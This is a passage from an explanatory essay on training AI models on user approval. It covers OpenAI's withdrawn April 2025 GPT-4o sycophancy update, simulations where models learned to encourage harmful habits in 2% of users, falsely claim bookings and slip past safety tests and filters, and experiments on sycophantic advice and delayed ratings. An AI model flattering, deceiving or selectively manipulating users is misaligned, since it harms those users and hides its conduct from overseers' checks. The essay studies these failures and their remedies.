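Such recordings also reduce users' privacy somewhat. They can show which sentence about an illness or a debt someone reread, even if the person never mentioned it, and a webcam also films the user's face and room. The workers in this study agreed to be recorded and were paid, and WildChat users got free access in return for their logs. Users choose to send follow-up messages to the assistant, but few think of their mouse movements as a message to anyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent even when companies train only on the text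 of conversations. Consent matters even more for mouse data because browsers require the user's permission before a website can use the camera, but not before it tracks the pointer.

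## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the limits of user approval

Most of the methods so far try to infer what users thought of single replies. OpenAI can observe this directly when users click ChatGPT's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 the company added those clicks to the training reward for GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. It withdrew the new version within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

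### How the update reached users

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* within days of the release and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. The second describes how the company trains a new version. The model first learns to imitate good answers, and then reinforcement learning adjusts it using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's use of memory and fresher training data.

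Before the release, automated tests looked good overall, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, though nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

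The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong with the model's behaviour. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

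OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when metrics look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first account, the company blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

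OpenAI established that the new reward included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic, and that its tests had missed the problem. It did not establish that the ratings caused the sycophancy. Its early assessment is that changes that had each looked beneficial may have done harm in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the shift larger. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

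Training an otherwise identical model without the thumbs signal would test this explanation, but neither account reports such a comparison.

To illustrate the suspected mechanism, suppose a user has quit a job to sell ice sculptures by post and asks what the assistant thinks. The main signal favours a candid reply, but a flattering one is more likely to get a thumbs-up.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
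|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a thumb up | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Combined reward, 30% weight on thumbs | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Combined reward, 50% weight on thumbs | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one once thumbs ratings have more than 43% of the weight. Suppose three separate changes each move 15% of the weight to signals that favour flattery as strongly as those ratings do. No single change, tested alone, would make the flattering reply score higher, but all three together would, because they move 45% of the weight.

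### Approval of single replies

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT rates a single reply, so OpenAI did not have to divide a conversation's rating among its turns. If OpenAI's explanation is right, the training went wrong even though the labels were attached to the correct replies. Reward overoptimisation, in which an estimate of approval becomes inaccurate on unfamiliar replies, does not fully explain the failure either, because real users seemed to like the new version.

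A different fault remains, since users can approve of a reply that doesn't serve them. They usually rate a reply before they have acted on it, and they can judge only what they know at that point. For example, a user may enjoy being encouraged to sell ice sculptures by post and lose money on the idea a few months later.

User approval had some value in this case, since user feedback was among the signals that alerted OpenAI after the release. But the problem did not show in the favourable average from a small test, and it became clear within two days of the full rollout.

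### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation how harmful training a model for user approval could be. They trained a small, initially well-behaved version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each conversation had only one or two rounds, so credit assignment was hardly an issue here either.

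| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the step | Leave out the risks, so that more users took it |
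| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

In the hotel example, the second row would mean telling the user that a room was booked when nobody had reserved one.

The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the first results do not show how common such users are. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style setting with a mixed population, in which most simulated users rewarded sound advice and a minority still rewarded encouragement. The descriptions of that minority suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

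Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the susceptible group shrank, and it occurred even when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If a model gives harmful replies to only 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not help much either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored the same.

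Two attempts at prevention had mixed results. The first added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy-style setting. They did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all. The filter was good at spotting open encouragement of harm but often missed this subtler steering.

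Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after training on simulated thumbs ratings. No real people took part, partly for ethical reasons, so the experiments show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would.

### Experiments with sycophantic advice

In a study of sycophantic advice published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and then tested people's reactions. On average the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts where an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

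The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, counting only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model took a side on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. The disputes came from the online posts, whose writers the community had already found at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified, regardless of what had happened.

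Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "I should apologize for what happened" from 1 to 7. Cheng and colleagues combined this item with two others, about making things better and changing one's own behaviour, into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how average ratings with the approving AI differed from those with the disapproving one.

| Measure | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
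|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

Willingness to repair fell by about half a point on the scale in the live chats and one and a half points in the imagined disputes. Among participants who wrote messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after approving ones. In the second experiment with imagined disputes, participants trusted a reply more if they believed a person had written it, but this belief did not significantly change how they judged the dispute.

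The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Disapproval could therefore have caused part of the differences by making people more willing to apologise. In the live chats, some participants may also have been right not to apologise, since neither version of GPT-4o took account of who was at fault. The imagined disputes are better evidence that approval misled people, while the live chats show that the effect also occurs in people's own conflicts.

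Training on either immediate ratings or retention would probably have favoured the approving AI. Retention had looked like the better sign of satisfaction in Chai's data, but in this study the participants most inclined to return were also less willing to repair a conflict. However, they reported only that they intended to return, and the researchers did not check whether anyone did.

### Thumbs on risky conversations

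User ratings from outside experiments show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study done mostly at Anthropic, analysed more than 500,000 conversations with the company's model Claude that users had marked with a thumb up or down. A language model rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. In some conversations, for example, Claude confirmed a user's belief that family members or government agencies were watching them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

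Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of harm had a higher share of thumbs up than average. When the text showed that harm had actually occurred, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average, but those who had acted against their own values or taken on moral judgements that were not their own gave far fewer.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret, which was often among the signs of harmful actions and judgements. An example is "it wasn't me", said about a message that Claude had drafted. Someone with a false belief usually does not know that it is false. Thumbs ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but they are much less useful for detecting harm that users do not notice.

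The study treats each thumb as a rating of the whole conversation, so it cannot show that users liked the particular replies that put them at risk, or how they would have rated more careful ones. Severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs was rare, occurring in 0.076% of a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025. Risk was much more common in personal matters, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind.

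### Combined signals and independent checks

OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A company can combine these ratings with other signals and make sure that user approval does not dominate.

Sharma and colleagues tested one such broader reward, a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 conversations that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more replies strengthened the reward model's influence, but the share of disempowering replies did not change much. The reward model therefore did not favour such replies as strongly as raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not steer the assistant away from them either. The AI grader that classified the replies was unreliable, and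 the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

A check can be more effective when it targets a known problem. Peng and colleagues knew that justified refusals could draw complaints, so they found those replies and corrected their labels, which led their reward model to favour refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI had no equivalent test for sycophancy in April 2025.

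Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such tests before release, using measures like the endorsement rate. These tests would probably catch a model that flatters everyone. They might not catch one that behaves badly only with a small group, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, unless they included conversations with users from that group. Expert testers can notice problems that nobody has written a test for, as some did at OpenAI, but their impressions help only if the company is willing to delay a release even when its metrics look good.

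### Ratings after the outcome is known

Another remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and that the assistant can influence this expectation. In simplified form, the two kinds of rating reflect

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

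where $U(s)$ is the value of outcome $s$ to the user. The outcomes in the first average follow the user's beliefs $b$ after the conversation, and those in the second follow the real probabilities $P$. A misleading reply can improve $b$ without improving $P$.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the one on offer has a 10% chance of being suitable. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant claims the television is suitable and the customer is 90% sure of this, the customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the real expected value is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest reply leads to no purchase and a value of 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the false claim, even though later ratings favour the honest reply.

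Liang and colleagues trained two shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated outcome. Then 200 people each used one of the assistants to shop for products that had to meet set requirements. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service a second time, and buyers could return the product.

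| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome (first row), so a live test based on immediate reactions can miss the problem. First ratings of the assistant trained on delayed ratings were correlated with the real value of people's decisions. The researchers found no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate ratings, apparently because that training had made approval a worse measure of quality.

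Delayed ratings are most useful when the outcome is clear and arrives soon, as with a television that either has 8K resolution or does not. The benefit was much smaller on a general test of sycophancy. The original model gave sycophantic answers 68.5% of the time. This rate rose to 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and fell to 66.7% after training on delayed ones.

Personal advice is harder to judge, even in hindsight. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded not to apologise never finds out how the other person would have responded to an apology. Some users also never recognise their mistakes. In the Claude conversations where users had acted on false beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that most still held those beliefs, so they might well have given another thumbs-up if asked again later.
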